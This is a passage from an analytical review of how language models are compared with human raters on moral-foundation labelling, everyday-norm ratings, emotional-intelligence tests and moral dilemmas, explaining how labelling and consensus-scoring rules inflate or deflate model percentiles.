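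Their examples are also debatable. In one, a Reddit user asks whether President Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. No rater marked a foundation, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. Authority seems a reasonable reading. Claude's stated reason for marking care was that the word "dictator" implied concern for people under his rule, but the Twitter guidelines discouraged this kind of inference about an author.

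In another example, a commenter calls a therapist's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, reasoning that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Again, no rater had marked any. But the Reddit raters could also choose "thin morality", a label for moral concern without a clear foundation, and *Mformer* counts that label as a "no" to all five. If Skorski and Landowska did the same, raters could have recognised this comment as moral and still been recorded as missing all five foundations.

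### The model's vote on its own score

When a language model is included as one more rater, its labels help determine the truth it is scored against. The same is true of human raters, but the effect can vary between raters because the method gives more weight to those with higher estimated reliability. Skorski and Landowska do not report how much the model's own vote changed its percentile. The following figures illustrate the problem and do not come from their data.

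Return to the rater who detects care in 50 percent of texts that express it and has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Add a model that detects 80 percent and has a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. The rater has said no, so the chance that the text expresses care is 12 percent. If the model says yes, the chance rises to 41 percent:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5\times0.8}{0.2\times0.5\times0.8+0.8\times0.9\times0.16}=0.41$$

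Counting the model's answer has made that answer look much more plausible. The text now counts as 0.41 of a true detection for the model and 0.41 of a miss for the rater.

| Rater's label | Before the model votes | Model says no | Model says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 12% | 3% | 41% |
| Yes | 56% | 23% | 86% |

A yes from the rater and a yes from the model are equally strong evidence here, since each is five times as likely when the text expresses care as when it doesn't. But a no from the model reduces the odds of care by a factor of 4.2, and a no from the rater by a factor of only 1.8. So under this method, a yes from the rater and a no from the model together mean that the rater probably raised a false alarm.

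If the error rates are right, all this is correct reasoning. The difficulty is that the method has to learn the error rates from the same labels, and two labels per text aren't enough to do so. In the example, out of every 10,000 texts, both would flag 928, the rater alone 872, the model alone 1,952, and neither 6,248. At least three accounts fit these counts perfectly:

| Assumption | Texts that express care | Rater detects | Rater's false alarms | Model detects | Model's false alarms |
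|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make mistakes | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| The model is always right | 29% | 32% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| The rater is always right | 18% | 100% | 0% | 52% | 24% |

The model is better than the rater in the first two accounts and much worse in the third. Choosing between these accounts requires either a third independent label for each text or assumptions made in advance.

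The percentiles for news depend more on the starting assumptions and on the model's own answers than those for Twitter and Reddit do, because news passages have fewer human labels. They have only about 1.3 each, and the model supplies 43 percent of the news labels. Twitter and Reddit texts average between three and four human labels, and the model supplies a little over a fifth of the total. Some news passages have several human labels, which helps narrow down the possible explanations of the labels.

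Researchers could avoid this by estimating the truth from human labels alone and scoring the language model against that estimate. To treat people equally, they would score each person against an estimate made from everyone else's labels, a leave-one-out comparison. Most news passages would have no other person's labels to compare with, which suggests that this corpus can't support a ranking of individuals.

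### Missing labels in the news corpus

The way researchers collected the news labels creates a more serious problem. Crowd workers read whole articles, but for each article the software randomly assigned them one foundation, and they highlighted the passages that seemed to express it. Someone assigned care could not mark a passage for fairness, however unfair the events in it. The procedure suited its original purpose of measuring how strongly particular words are associated with each foundation.

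A highlight for care records a "yes" for care but no answer for the other four foundations. The latent-truth model for fairness, however, requires some "no" labels. The published figures suggest that Skorski and Landowska counted a highlight for one foundation as a "no" for the other four.

Their agreement statistic is one sign of this. For yes-or-no labels, it equals twice the share of agreement, minus one. Suppose each highlight has a one-in-five chance of being for care, whatever the passage says. Two raters who highlight the same passage will both mark care 4 percent of the time and both mark something else 64 percent of the time, so they will agree about care on 68 percent of passages, which gives a score of 0.36. The published scores for the five foundations on news range from 0.33 to 0.44, compared with 0.52 to 0.71 on Twitter and 0.64 to 0.83 on Reddit. The news score for "any moral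 content" was 1.00, as it must be if every label is a highlight for something.

People's average balanced accuracy on news was between 62 and 64 percent for every foundation, compared with 67 to 76 percent on Twitter and Reddit. The narrow range on news is also consistent with random assignment, which would tend to make accuracy similar across foundations.

If this reading is right, many of the human misses on news come from questions that people were never asked. Suppose two people highlight a passage about an employer who cheats and endangers workers, one for care and one for fairness. The first would be recorded as finding no fairness content and the second as finding no care content. The language models answered all five questions about every passage. Both the models' high percentiles on news and the 58 percent human miss rate would then be weak evidence of how well people detect moral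 content. The Twitter and Reddit results don't have this flaw, and people also missed about half of the estimated moral content there.

### How the labelling rule changes the verdict

Other studies of the same Reddit comments used simpler rules to decide what a text expresses, and reached different conclusions about the models.

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, counted a moral foundation as present in a comment if at least half of the raters marked it. They excluded comments on French politics because agreement was low, and comments that some raters called moral and others non-moral. This left 5,594 of the 17,886 comments in the corpus. They then compared the raters and the models using a leave-one-out method, and published the results for the comments on everyday life.

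GPT-4 did better than the average rater, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.59. Its advantage was largest on care and purity and very small on fairness and authority. GPT-4 scored slightly lower, at 0.69 against 0.71, when Bulla and colleagues compared it with the best rater for each foundation. The best rater scored 0.67 on authority and GPT-4 only 0.23, but every recall figure for that foundation is a multiple of one quarter, so the comparison may be based on as few as four comments labeled positive for authority.

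The result also changed with the question. GPT-4 beat four of the six raters at detecting whether a comment had any moral content, but its overall F1 score on that task was lower than theirs, 0.81 against 0.84.

Leave-one-out scoring makes this a cleaner comparison than one in which the model's labels help determine the correct answer. But the study removed disputed comments, and with them many cases where a minority opinion might have been reasonable. Skorski and Landowska criticise the study for this, and they kept disputed comments in their own.

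Earlier in 2025, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, they had used the most inclusive rule, which counts a foundation as present if even one rater marked it. *Mformer* and other earlier work had done the same. Under this rule, language models seemed to miss much of the moral content. The paper concluded that the models had "fundamental limitations" and did worse than DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the human labels.

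Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both papers, so its results on Reddit show how much the verdict changed:

| Foundation | Misses, any single flag | Misses, latent truth | False alarms, any single flag | False alarms, latent truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |

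Any difference in the prompts probably explains only a small part of the change. Claude's miss rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the prompt in *The Moral Gap*, but the differences between the two papers range from 26 to 62 points. The later paper attributes the earlier result to the inclusive rule, though the model's vote on its own score could also have reduced its misses.

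A made-up example shows how a rule can do this without any change in the answers. Three raters label 1,000 comments. All three flag 100 comments, two flag another 100, one flags 300, and nobody flags the remaining 500. A model flags 95, 85, 90 and 30 comments in these four groups.

| Rule | Positive comments | Model's misses | Model's false alarms | Average rater's misses | Average rater's false alarms |
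|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single flag | 500 | 46% | 6% | 47% | 0% |
| Majority | 200 | 10% | 15% | 17% | 12.5% |

The model's balanced accuracy is higher than the average rater's under the majority rule (87.5 percent against 85) but lower under the single-flag rule (74 percent against 77). Part of the raters' advantage under the single-flag rule is automatic, because any comment a rater flags counts as positive, so a rater's flag can never be a false alarm.

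People can also have a high miss rate under the single-flag rule. In the example, the average person misses almost half of the positive comments because the rule counts every comment that any of the three raters flagged. *The Moral Gap* compared language models with DeBERTa and did not score individual people. DeBERTa was trained on labels made by the single-flag rule, while the language models had to infer how inclusive the raters' standard was.

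## Why a model that predicts the average outranks most individuals

Researchers can avoid choosing a labelling rule by asking people to rate items on a scale and treating the average rating as the target. A model that predicts this average well will usually rank above most of the raters. Its rank comes partly from what it has learned and partly from comparing an estimate of an average with individual opinions.

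### Four models and 555 everyday scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 555 people in the United States on questions of everyday manners. The study paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, which also made 555 scenarios. In January 2023, each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

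The researchers gave the models a different task. They asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals. They repeated this five times per scenario and averaged the model's answers. They then scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a person's or model's answers and the group's mean ratings.

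| Model | Error | Error after rounding | People outscored | People outscored after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

All four models date from 2025. The rounded figures come from a check in which Strimling and colleagues rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, because people could give only whole numbers. Rounding lowered each model by at most two percentile points, and GPT-4.5 then did worse than two of the 555 people. The paper's abstract gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 and the rounded figures for the others, which exaggerates the gap between them. In another check, the researchers compared each person with the models on that person's own 50 scenarios, and the results hardly changed.

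The models' ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91 percent of the variance in the mean ratings and GPT-4.5's for 89 percent, yet GPT-5 had the larger average error. GPT-5 captured the relative appropriateness of the scenarios slightly better but placed them less accurately on the scale.

Some of the errors were large. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 1.5 points below the human average. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while these models interpreted the behavior as someone reading alone during the service. GPT-5 instead overestimated the average by 1.6 points. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling at the movies as less acceptable.

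Across all scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. The models therefore tended to misjudge the same scenarios in the same direction, though they also made mistakes of their own. For example, GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 4.7 points below the human average. The other three models were within 1.2 points of that average.

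### The cost of having an opinion

A person's rating is the group's mean plus a personal deviation, which may be a sincere opinion, a slip or a habit of rating everything generously. The size of that deviation counts as the person's error whatever its cause, so a person scores perfectly only if their rating equals the mean. A model that estimates the mean errs only by the distance between its estimate and the mean.

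A model that predicts the average can outrank every rater in a divided group by giving a score that none of them gave, as in the earlier example of a joke that raters scored either 1 or 5. The rounding check removes the benefit of decimals, but the rounded scores are still estimates of the mean.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 for the mean ratings, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The standard error is the spread of individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, so the spread is

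$$0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0$$

If ratings follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 times the spread, or 1.6 points. Averaging *k* people's ratings divides this error by the square root of *k*. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is therefore what one would expect from

$$k = \left(\frac{1.6}{0.68}\right)^2 \approx 6$$

people. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches four or five people, GPT-5 about four, and Claude Sonnet 4 between three and four.

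This estimate assumes that the median scenario represents all scenarios and that people's deviations are independent. It also ignores the error in the recorded means, which makes the models look slightly worse than they are. The number of ratings per scenario is uncertain, because 555 people rating 50 scenarios each should supply 50, not 40. With 50, GPT-4.5 would match about seven people. Squaring the errors would penalise its few very large mistakes more heavily and would probably lower that number.

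The percentiles offer a partial check on the typical human error of 1.6 calculated from the standard error. In the table, 4 percent of people had an error below 0.95 and 0.4 percent had one below 0.75. A lognormal (a skewed bell curve) drawn through these two points also closely fits the other six percentiles. Its mean is 1.56, which agrees well with 1.6, although that mean lies far beyond the published points.

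The same curve gives a rough idea of where small panels would rank among individuals:

| People averaged | Expected error | Individuals outscored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 99.9% |

If these estimates are about right, three people with ordinary knowledge of manners could reach the 97th percentile by averaging their ratings. A model could score above the 95th percentile on this kind of test and still do worse than a panel of four or five people, so it is useful to report rater equivalence alongside the percentile.

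Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, praises the study but draws the opposite conclusion about its fairness, arguing that the game is rigged in favour of humans because the right answers are defined by what humans typically say. That is true of people as a group, but an individual benefits only because their own rating makes up about one-fortieth of the mean. This brings a participant roughly 2.5 percent closer to the mean than an equally typical outsider would be, which is tiny compared with the gain from averaging.

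Scoring everyone against other individuals instead of the mean would reduce the model's advantage but not remove it. Under the same assumptions, two random people's ratings would differ by about 2.3 points, while GPT-4.5's estimate would differ from a random person's rating by about 1.8.

As in the Alternative Annotator Test, a model that reproduced the human distribution exactly would do worse than one that always gave the best single answer. Here the first model would have a typical error of 1.6 points and rank near the middle of the group, far below GPT-4.5.

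### Opinions and reports of a norm

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that people and models did not have identical tasks. They defend the comparison by arguing that an appropriateness rating is less a personal preference than a report of a norm that people believe they share. They cite psychological research in which people infer others' attitudes when making social judgments. On this view, someone who rates reading in church a 2 is mistaken about the norm, and the model that comes closer to the average estimates the norm more accurately.

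The defence is plausible for many scenarios. Someone who enjoys singing on buses may still know that other passengers would mind, and rate it accordingly. The defence is less convincing where people disagree about what the norm should be. The study's prompt describes these judgments as a "subjective 'impression' or 'feeling'", which fits a personal opinion at least as well as a report of the norm.

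If the defence is right, individuals' deviations are mistakes rather than opinions, but averaging still cancels them. The model would deserve credit for predicting the norm better than most individuals, but a small panel could still predict it better than the model.

Individuals can also score worse because they use the scale differently. Someone who ranks all 50 scenarios in exactly the same order as the group, but rates each one 1.5 points higher, has an error of 1.5 and ranks below all four models, despite differing from the group only in leniency. Strimling and colleagues suggest that future studies ask both people and models to predict the group's average, which would at least tell people to match the group's use of the scale.

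### Giving people and models the same task

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compared estimates of American norms from 320 people and six language models across 555 everyday scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so their lead in the earlier study did not come only from asking people for their own views.

People often gave extreme ratings, treating behaviour as simply right or wrong, even when asked to estimate an average. This gives Strimling and colleagues' defence some support, since many people seem to answer the two questions in a similar way. It also suggests a weakness in human estimates. A person who believes that everyone condemns an act will predict an average near zero, but the average is that low only if almost nobody disagrees.

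The models outperformed individuals but not groups. Averaging people's estimates greatly improved accuracy because their errors differed. The models' errors were similar, both between models and between runs of the same model, so averaging their estimates helped little. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best because people and models made different errors.

In the study by Strimling and colleagues, the four models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.5, so averaging the models would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth if their errors were equally large. Averaging four people with independent errors would halve it.

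*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) found the same pattern in emotion recognition. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, started with higher accuracy than people, but larger human groups overtook groups of GPT-4o answers. In one task, the human groups reached 99.8 percent accuracy and the GPT-4o groups 95.9 percent. In another, the figures were 96.0 and 92.4 percent, and adding more GPT-4o answers did not improve accuracy.

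Another way to match the tasks is to ask both people and models for their own views and their predictions. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) did this in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, with 4,407 statements, 2,046 people and 35 models. For each statement, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", respondents said whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would agree. Each person judged 50 statements.

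Respondents got one score for how often their own view matched the human majority and another for how often they predicted the majority correctly. The final score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). To keep the comparison fair, Nguyen and colleagues scored the models on the same 50 statements as each person. Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored about a third.

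Predicting the consensus brings a high rank only if the predictions are accurate. A model that always gave the majority's view would have scored 100 percent and outranked nearly everyone, but these models did not predict that view well enough. Many of them were small or old even when the study appeared, so the results don't show how the best models of 2026 would do. People also had an advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority, though Nguyen and colleagues report that an alternative scoring method gave similar results.

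Asking a model for its own view instead of a prediction of the average may change little. In this study, the models' answers to the two questions differed about 10 percent of the time. A language model learns from text by many people, so its "own" rating may already resemble an average.

Trott's experiments with GPT-4 support this. Trott gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as people for rating English words, and didn't ask it to predict an average. He then recruited new people to rate the same words and compared both sets of ratings with published averages from earlier raters, so the new participants' ratings didn't affect those averages. He measured correlation instead of distance, so a habit of rating everything high or low didn't lower a person's score.

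| What the raters judged | GPT-4's correlation | Average person's correlation | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely two uses of a word are related | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete a word is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How much a word sounds like what it means | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

GPT-4 outscored about 70 percent of people on concreteness and 80 percent on positive or negative meaning. Although these percentiles are similar, a group of three people was enough to beat GPT-4 on concreteness, while it took 11 on positive or negative meaning. The group size needed also depends on how correlation is measured. With another common measure, no group in the study beat GPT-4 on positive or negative meaning.

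The three ways of matching the tasks therefore measure different things. Asking people to predict the average tests whether the model predicts public opinion better than they do. Asking the model for its own rating tests how it would rank as one more participant. Comparing the model with averages of several people's ratings is most useful for a team that would otherwise pay for a panel.

### Emotional intelligence tests scored by consensus

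Psychologists faced the same scoring problem long before language models, because questions about emotions often have no agreed answer key. The best-known test of emotional intelligence as an ability is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) describes how the test's developers proposed to score it by consensus. An answer chosen by 75 percent of respondents scores 0.75 of a point.

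When per-rater scoring is applied to people, the highest score goes to someone who always picks the most popular answer. A perceptive person who notices something most people miss loses points for it.

Scoring against experts did not solve the problem, because the experts mostly agreed with everyone else. Fiori and colleagues gave the test to 729 people in Belgium and found that the two scoring methods correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 for its main parts. Most questions were too easy to distinguish between people with high ability, so the test was better at identifying low ability. In one section on recognising emotions in pictures, the most common answer to 28 of 30 questions was that the emotion was not present.

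*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test, SECEU, for both people and models. It has 40 short stories, each followed by four emotions a character might feel. Respondents divide ten points among the emotions. In one story, a model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and its builder finds a part she could improve. The 541 students who took the test gave an average of 3.56 points to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated".

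These averages serve as the answer key. For each story, a respondent's distance from the key is the square root of the sum of the four squared differences, and the respondent's score is the average distance over the stories. The students' mean score was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82, and GPT-4's was 1.89. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-4's score to an "emotional quotient" of 117, on a scale where the human average is 100, and reported that GPT-4 outscored 89 percent of people.

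Averaging people's answers would again produce a high rank. If the distance shrinks with the square root of the panel's size, GPT-4 was about as close to the key as an average of two students:

$$\left(\frac{2.79}{1.89}\right)^2 \approx 2.2$$

The test's validation suggests the same effect. Three experts took it, and each did better than at least 73 percent of the students, while their average did better than 99 percent. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that consensus scoring is valid. But if they averaged the experts' answers before scoring them, one would expect a large improvement from any three people with reasonable scores.

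A respondent can even do well without reading the stories. Splitting the points evenly, 2.5 for each emotion, gives a distance of 1.69 on the aeroplane story and 1.12 on the paper's other printed example, about a woman with a tumour that doctors are unlikely to cure. The average of the two, 1.40, equals the best score among the 541 students on the whole test. The students' mean distance was at least 2.19 on every story, so an even split beats the average student on both examples. Two stories may not represent all 40, though, and an even split would do worse where one emotion clearly dominates.

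That may help explain why SECEU placed Babbage and Curie, two weak early models from OpenAI, at or above the human average, with emotional quotients of 100 and 102. *EQ-Bench* (2023), which introduced a rival test, notes these scores and attributes them partly to the use of human averages as the answer key. Wang and colleagues had also kept only each model's best result from several prompting methods, which gave the models another advantage.

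The study checked whether models and people found the same stories hard, since a difference could suggest that they reached their scores differently. The correlation between Babbage's pattern of difficulty and people's was −0.12, compared with an average of 0.20 between individual students and the group. Overall, Babbage was about as close to the key as a typical student, but it tended to be close on different stories.

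Even on the MSCEIT, GPT-4 did not outrank most people on every part. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave it the text-based parts of the Russian version three times and compared its scores with Russian norms, where the average is 100. It scored 117 to 128 on understanding emotions and 103 to 110 on managing them, but only 85 to 88 on using emotions to help with thinking. In the two sections behind the lowest score, 40 percent of its answers changed between runs. A model can therefore score well on one part of a consensus-based test without having learned the whole consensus.

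Models can also do well without the advantage of predicting an average, as tests with other kinds of answer key show. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests whose correct answers came from experts or psychological theories. For example, relief is the correct answer to a question about what someone probably feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the original validation studies.

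This is better evidence of knowledge about emotions than a small distance from a human average is. But many of the participants were undergraduates, and the questions from some tests were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Schlegel and colleagues also compared averages and did not calculate the models' percentiles.

The revised MSCEIT no longer uses consensus scoring. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight psychologists were given manuals summarising the relevant research. They first marked the possible answers on their own, then discussed their disagreements, four of them in person. Questions with no clear answer were removed. The new key therefore doesn't reward people for sharing the most common opinion, but the test also leaves out questions on which well-informed people could not agree.

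## What a high percentile on moral questions shows

A model at the 95th percentile on a moral test has matched the test's standard more closely than 95 percent of the raters did. That result alone doesn't show that the model recognises moral language, predicts what people will judge, gives the verdict most people give, or judges well, though readers may take it as evidence of any of these. Each claim needs a further premise. The table applies the four claims to the case of a manager who secretly reads an employee's private messages.

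| Claim | What the model does | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises moral language | Notices that "he had no right to read those" expresses a moral concern | The raters' labels are a sound standard |
| It predicts what people will judge | Estimates that 80 percent of people would condemn the manager | The model knows how much weight a particular group of people gives to that concern |
| It gives the verdict most people give | Condemns the manager when asked for its own view | The model's own answers follow its prediction of the majority's |
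| It judges well | Condemns the manager for reasons that hold up | The majority is right about such cases, and the model would stay right if the details changed |

Skorski and Landowska's study tested how well models recognize moral foundations, but a rater can notice an appeal to loyalty in a speech and still find the speech vile. The study of everyday norms by Strimling and colleagues tested how well models predict people's judgments, which an anthropologist can do well for a society whose morals she rejects. A model could also get a low percentile because its correct judgments differ from most people's.

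### A minority that always loses

Suppose 70 percent of a large population hold one moral outlook and 30 percent another, and the two groups give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question on a test. Researchers then score each person by how often that person agrees with a randomly chosen rater.

| Respondent | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Model that always gives the majority's answer | 70% |
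| Member of the majority | 70% |
| Member of the majority who clicks the wrong answer on one item in ten | 66% |
| Model that gives each answer as often as people do | 58% |
| Someone who tosses a coin for every answer | 50% |
| Member of the minority | 30% |

Every member of the minority ranks below someone who answers by tossing coins. Some of them may have the best arguments in the population, but the score doesn't measure the quality of arguments. If the researchers had recruited from a country where the proportions were reversed, the same people would have ranked at the top with the same answers and reasons.

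A model that always sides with the majority shares the top score with 70 percent of people. If each of those people slips even once on a long test, the model outscores everyone and reaches the 100th percentile. A model that exactly reproduces the population's division of opinion outscores only the minority, which puts it at about the 30th percentile.

In practice, the same people are rarely in the minority on every question. If different people make up the 30 percent each time, no one group ends up at the bottom, though a model that always sides with the majority still outranks everyone. Researchers can check how fixed the minority is by testing whether the same raters agree with one another across questions.

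Averaging people's preferences can also put a minority at a disadvantage. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and other researchers proposed learning each participant's preferences and averaging them into one policy. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this proposal for two groups, each with uniform preferences. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. If people misstate their preferences to gain influence, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome of the kind the paper studied. Ranking models by agreement is harsher on the minority than averaging honestly reported preferences, because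 the top score goes to a model that gives the majority's answer in every dispute.

### Forecasting divided opinion

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), a project that predates today's chatbots, tried to predict moral disagreement without settling it. The researchers collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster shut the door on an insurance salesperson who had barely had a chance to speak. All seven people who judged the case blamed the salesperson.

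The researchers kept all 626,714 judgments and asked models to predict how a community would divide over each anecdote. They called this descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, as opposed to prescriptive ethics, the study of what is right.

A prediction of 50 percent could mean either that everyone is likely to agree but the model can't predict the verdict, or that the community is almost certain to split evenly. To separate these cases, Lourie and colleagues had some of their models predict a range of possible splits, so that a model could assign a high probability to disagreement.

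Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested language models on dilemmas from the same forum. They used 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgments each, and rewrote the posts to make them harder to recognise from training data. They asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the best GPT models, 28 for Claude models and 22 for a panel of different models.

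A constant prediction of 50 percent would have done about as well as the GPT models. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly from near-ties to near-unanimity, so it would have been off by roughly 25 points on average. On the most divisive dilemmas, it would have been off by no more than 10 points, while the GPT models were off by about 34. The models did well where nearly everyone agreed, but on the divisive dilemmas they often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

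These results reflect the models' own verdicts more than their ability to predict, because the researchers sampled answers repeatedly instead of asking for percentages. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

Models can also share the majority's preferences but show them much more strongly than people do. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave the self-driving car dilemmas to versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. On a scale where 1 would mean always saving people over animals, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 and people scored 0.6. For saving those who were obeying the law, the scores were 0.6 and 0.3. Comparing only majority verdicts would count GPT-4 as correct on both preferences and miss the difference in strength.

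### Whose judgments a model predicts

A model's percentile among raters from one country doesn't necessarily apply among raters from another. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for every scenario.

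All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43 to 49 percent of the real spread. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences over what is vulgar.

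*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) seems to contradict this. It compared 20 models, the newest from 2025, with national averages from two large surveys of moral attitudes. The best models correlated at about 0.90 with one of the surveys. Averaged over all models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest.

Mohammadi and colleagues calculated one correlation over all combinations of country and topic, so a model can score well by predicting that people everywhere object to some acts more than others. Suppose one country rates cheating on taxes 1 out of 10 and divorce 7, and another rates them 2 and 6. A model that answers 1.5 and 6.5 for both countries still has a correlation of 0.98 with these four ratings. Eriksson and colleagues instead calculated a separate correlation for each scenario, so a model could score well only by predicting how societies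 differ.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether models track how strongly people in different countries favour one side of a moral trade-off. In 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, the rank correlation was only 0.086, where 0 means no relationship.

Asking in the local language helps a little. It reduced the error in the study by Eriksson and colleagues, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that changing the language changed the verdicts of 13 open-weight models, but that the models applied similar moral ideas in every language.

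When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest society. But the models' answers without a named society weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A user who asks for a moral opinion without naming a country may therefore get the model's version of American opinion.

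### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of people and models, and the reasons they gave. It used 500 items from ETHICS, a set of short moral questions in English, with 100 from each of five areas: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five raters with a broadly Central European background judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models followed the same instructions.

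The three leading models agreed with the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. Two raters agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, which implies that another rater of the same kind would match the majority of three raters on 88 to 93 percent of yes-or-no items. The models therefore matched the majority about as often as another rater would, or slightly less often.

For everyday wrongs and some of the excuses, raters and models could choose among ten moral principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles that two respondents both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks avoiding harm and respect, and the other picks avoiding harm and keeping promises, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 1/3. Where only one reason was allowed, they measured how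 often two respondents chose the same one.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind judgments of excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason for a verdict about justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Models often gave different reasons from people, but people also often differed from one another. On the principles behind excuses, a model's overlap with a person was only slightly lower than one person's overlap with another. The low figure of 0.235 is therefore weak evidence that models reason very differently from people.

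The direction of the differences between models and people is better evidence. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The reply is, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57 percent). The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did. Because the pool had only five raters, one or two people's habits could explain some of this contrast.

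A difference in reasons matters if it changes the verdict on another case. A model that rejects the toll excuse because theft is wrong might accept "No, because I painted this car", which is just as irrelevant but involves no wrongdoing. In a somewhat similar item from the study, someone is asked whether they should walk the dog soon and says no, because they walked him yesterday. All three raters called the excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong and one accepted it.

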